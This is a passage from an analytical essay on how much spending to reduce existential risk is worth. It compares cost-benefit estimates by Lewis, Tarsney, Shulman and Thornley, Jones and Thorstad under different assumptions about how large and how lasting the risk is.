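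Nobody knows how much a given amount of spending would reduce extinction risk. Lewis assumes that $1 billion a year would cut it by a hundredth. Over a century that is $100 billion for 0.01v, or $12.50 per year of life. Tarsney's deliberately cautious estimate is that $1 million raises humanity's chance of survival by 2 × 10^-14. Under a constant 20% risk, that gains about one month of life, at a cost of $12.5 million per year of life (own arithmetic). The pessimistic model is compatible with both estimates. Lewis's makes prevention better value than the best health charities, while Tarsney's makes each year of life a million times more expensive than Lewis's does.

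### The case from people alive now

The case for prevention doesn't have to count future people. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit test that US agencies already use for measures such as road safety rules. An agency estimates how much Americans will pay for a small cut in their own risk of death, and uses this to calculate the value of saving one life in expectation. A measure passes if the lives it saves are worth more than it costs.

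Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates that the risk over the next hundred years is 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. Together these make about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

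Their programme includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, taking nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They calculate the benefit as follows:

- A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the programme lowers each American's risk of death by 0.055 points.
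- Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7% a year, as if the whole benefit came after ten years, leaves $646 billion.

About $517 billion of this goes to Americans alive today, so the programme is worth its cost even if we count only the benefits to them. Shulman and Thornley consider a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points more realistic. If we use that figure, value each life at $11.8 million and apply a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over twenty times the cost.

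#### Why this benefit rises with the risk

These steps start from a cut of 0.1 points and don't use the 17% risk, but that risk affects how plausible the cut is. If the programme always removed the same fraction of the risk, it would break even at a risk of about 11% per century (own arithmetic), so only pessimists would have reason to pay for it.

This differs from the Simple Model because people alive now lose about the same amount in a catastrophe however dangerous later centuries are. Lewis puts the loss at an average of 32.5 years each, or about 250 billion years in total. Someone who would otherwise live another forty years can still expect more than 38 if the risk of extinction is 20% per century. But humanity's expected future shrinks as the risk rises. So when a higher risk lets people remove more danger, nothing offsets the gain to people alive now. The table gives the value, in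 years of life, of a 10% reduction in risk, assuming the catastrophe would come soon (own arithmetic).

| Per-century risk | Total benefit on the Simple Model | Part that goes to people alive now |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 billion | 12.5 billion |
| 20% | 80 billion | 5 billion |
| 2% | 80 billion | 0.5 billion |
| 0.1% | 80 billion | 0.025 billion |

The right-hand column is part of the total, so adding the two would count people alive now twice. Someone who counts all generations equally and accepts the Simple Model should still value the reduction equally at every level of risk. But someone who cares only about people alive now should value it 200 times as much at 20% as at 0.1%.

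Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds the same pattern in an economic model of a single AI risk about ten years away. The best share of income to spend on prevention depends on the size of the risk, how effectively money reduces it, and how much people value the rest of their lives. Under his central assumptions, the best share is 8.3% of GDP a year for a risk of 0.5%, 15.8% for a risk of 1%, and 23.2% for a risk of 2%. Jones gives no weight to future generations in these figures.

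### Doubts about the risks and the costs

The weakest part of Shulman and Thornley's calculation is the estimate that the programme would cut risk by 0.1 percentage points. They admit they lack the space to defend it fully. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the estimate easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. On their conservative assumptions, the programme breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 points (own arithmetic), so a moderate overestimate would reverse the result.

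Their budget also matches the assumed risks poorly. About $300 billion of the $320 billion they itemise goes to biosecurity, while AI and nuclear war, which account for most of the risk, get only $10 billion each. To achieve the whole cut alone, biosecurity would have to remove about a third of the pandemic risk that Ord's figure implies for the decade (own arithmetic). But that figure covers only existential catastrophes, so the risk of a pandemic that kills five billion people should be higher.

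Shulman and Thornley have a better argument for the pandemic measures, one that doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. At that cost, lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost.

The risk estimates are uncertain. The 17% figure rests on the assumption that every full-scale nuclear war would kill at least five billion people, but some researchers doubt that smoke from burning cities would ruin harvests so badly. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative, and grant that the danger may be lower this decade than in later ones. The result also depends on the value placed on a year of healthy life. At $100,000, the benefit is $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American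 researchers often use for medical treatments, the benefit is less than the cost.

Passing a government's test is also much easier than competing with the best charities. Worldwide, the programme would save about five million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each (own arithmetic). A commenter under Lewis's 2018 post put the cost of malaria nets at $3,000 to $7,000 per life saved. Lewis found that prevention costs about $9,200 per year of life if only people alive now count and the risk is 1% per century. He concluded that prevention was probably not the best use of money, though it compared well with extra healthcare spending in rich countries.

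The same commenter estimated that AI safety research would cost $125 per life saved, assuming that a single payment of $1 billion would cut the risk over fifty years from 10% to 9.9%. The higher risk explains only part of the difference, because Lewis's $1 billion buys the same proportional cut in only one year's risk.

Counting future people makes Shulman and Thornley's programme look better, even under the pessimistic model. If the risk is 20% in every century and every catastrophe causes extinction, a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.005v, or four billion years of life. The programme then costs $100 per year of life, the same as the best health charities, or $20 if it cuts risk by 0.5 percentage points, the estimate they prefer (own arithmetic). If these estimates of its effectiveness are right, prevention would remain a reasonable competitor for charitable money even if the danger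 were permanent.

Economic models can estimate how much safety would be worth without showing that money can buy it. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a social planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove an AI risk of only about 1% completely. When Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of them, it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. He still thinks the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, according to a Stanford article by Gilson (2026). One year of that spending, over $310 billion, would pay for most of Shulman and Thornley's ten-year programme.

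### Thorstad's four consequences

#### How much consequentialism demands

Consequentialism is the view that people should do whatever has the best consequences. Critics have long complained that it demands too much, because it seems to require people to give much of their savings to the poor. The possible size of the future makes this complaint more serious, because people might have to neglect poverty and racial injustice to prevent extinction or save for later generations. Thorstad replies that preventing extinction and saving for later generations are both worth less if existential risk is high, so consequentialists may do better to help people now.

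This removes only the extra demand to prevent extinction, since a consequentialist would still have to help the poor. It also holds only if the risk stays high. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, a 10% reduction is worth 16v instead of 0.1v, and that demand returns. Savings meant for people two centuries from now would keep 64% of their expected value (own arithmetic).

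Shulman and Thornley limit the demand in another way. A government that gave full weight to future people might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, and voters would reject that policy. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because it would fund the best measures and because measures overlap. For example, if safer research and better monitoring would each halve a 1% risk from engineered pathogens, whichever started first would remove 0.5 percentage points and the other only 0.25.

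This argument works at any level of risk, but it concerns what governments can ask of voters. If the future is valuable enough, a consequentialist might still have to make great sacrifices for the small reduction in risk that remains.

#### The argument for longtermism

Thorstad discusses a strong form of longtermism. It holds that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to best overall is also close to best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. Many longtermists use preventing extinction as their main example. Thorstad thinks this argument may fail in many decisions if risk is high and stays high.

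Even if the pessimistic model is right, most of the benefit of prevention comes after this century. At a constant risk of 20% per century, surviving this century is worth 5v, of which 4v comes later. The argument for prevention therefore fails only if the alternatives are at least as good, which depends on how much risk a given amount of money removes.

In the forum discussion that Mathers started, one commenter argued that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill had answered a related paper of Thorstad's before he wrote it. Their example, as the commenter summarised it, is that a donation to asteroid monitoring does more than twice as much good in the long term as a donation to the best global health charity does in the short term. The commenter was defending this answer to Thorstad, not longtermism itself. Another commenter replied that a high risk from AI weakens the example,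 because AI might soon make asteroid monitoring irrelevant.

How much high risk weakens the example depends on whether the risk is temporary. If AI poses a 20% risk for a single century, the expected value of monitoring falls by a fifth, which is too little to eliminate a twofold advantage. If the risk is 20% every century instead of 0.1%, the expected value falls about 200-fold, which would eliminate the advantage unless the original estimate already allowed for the higher risk (own arithmetic).

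Permanently high risk lowers the value of other longtermist projects more than it lowers the value of prevention. A reform that made every later century slightly better would be worth about 250 times less at a constant risk of 20% per century than at 0.1%, because people could expect to enjoy it for a much shorter time. A given relative reduction in this century's risk is worth the same in both cases (own arithmetic). If Thorstad is right about future risk, longtermists have less reason to favour the far future, but more reason to choose prevention over their other projects.

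#### Discounting without a preference for the present

Some opponents of longtermism give later benefits less weight simply because they are later, which many philosophers find hard to justify. Thorstad suggests that high existential risk could have a similar effect even without this preference, because there may be nobody alive to enjoy the benefits. The table compares the weight of a benefit at different times (own arithmetic).

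| Years from now | 20% risk in every century | 20% this century, then 0.1% | Preference for the present of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 80% | 37% |
| 500 | 33% | 80% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 79% | 0.005% |
| 5,000 | 0.001% | 76% | almost 0% |

Constant high risk can justify heavily discounting very distant benefits, as a preference for the present would, but it discounts benefits in the next few centuries much less. If the danger ends after this century, the distant future keeps most of its weight. Uncertainty also weakens the effect, because a 10% chance of lasting safety keeps the future's weight close to 10% for thousands of years. Even if the danger is permanent, Ng's objection that reducing extinction risk changes the discount rate still applies.

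#### How much existential risk matters

Thorstad concludes that reducing existential risk may matter less than many pessimists suppose, and that pessimism weakens the case for reducing it. He accepts that some efforts may be worth their cost for the benefit of people alive today, and has some sympathy with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on reducing existential risk.

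The first part of this conclusion has little force against pessimists who expect the danger to end soon or expect later centuries to be far more valuable. But prevention could lose its special status for other reasons. Alexandrie and Eden argue in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?* that, in standard population models, some other interventions have social benefits that make them at least as cost-effective as reducing extinction risk.

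The second part is wrong for anyone who cares mainly about people alive now. If the same money reduces a higher risk by more percentage points, pessimism gives them more reason to fund prevention, even if the danger never ends. That reason applies to vaccines and AI safety research, which could save billions of people alive today, but much less to refuges from which a few survivors could rebuild civilization.
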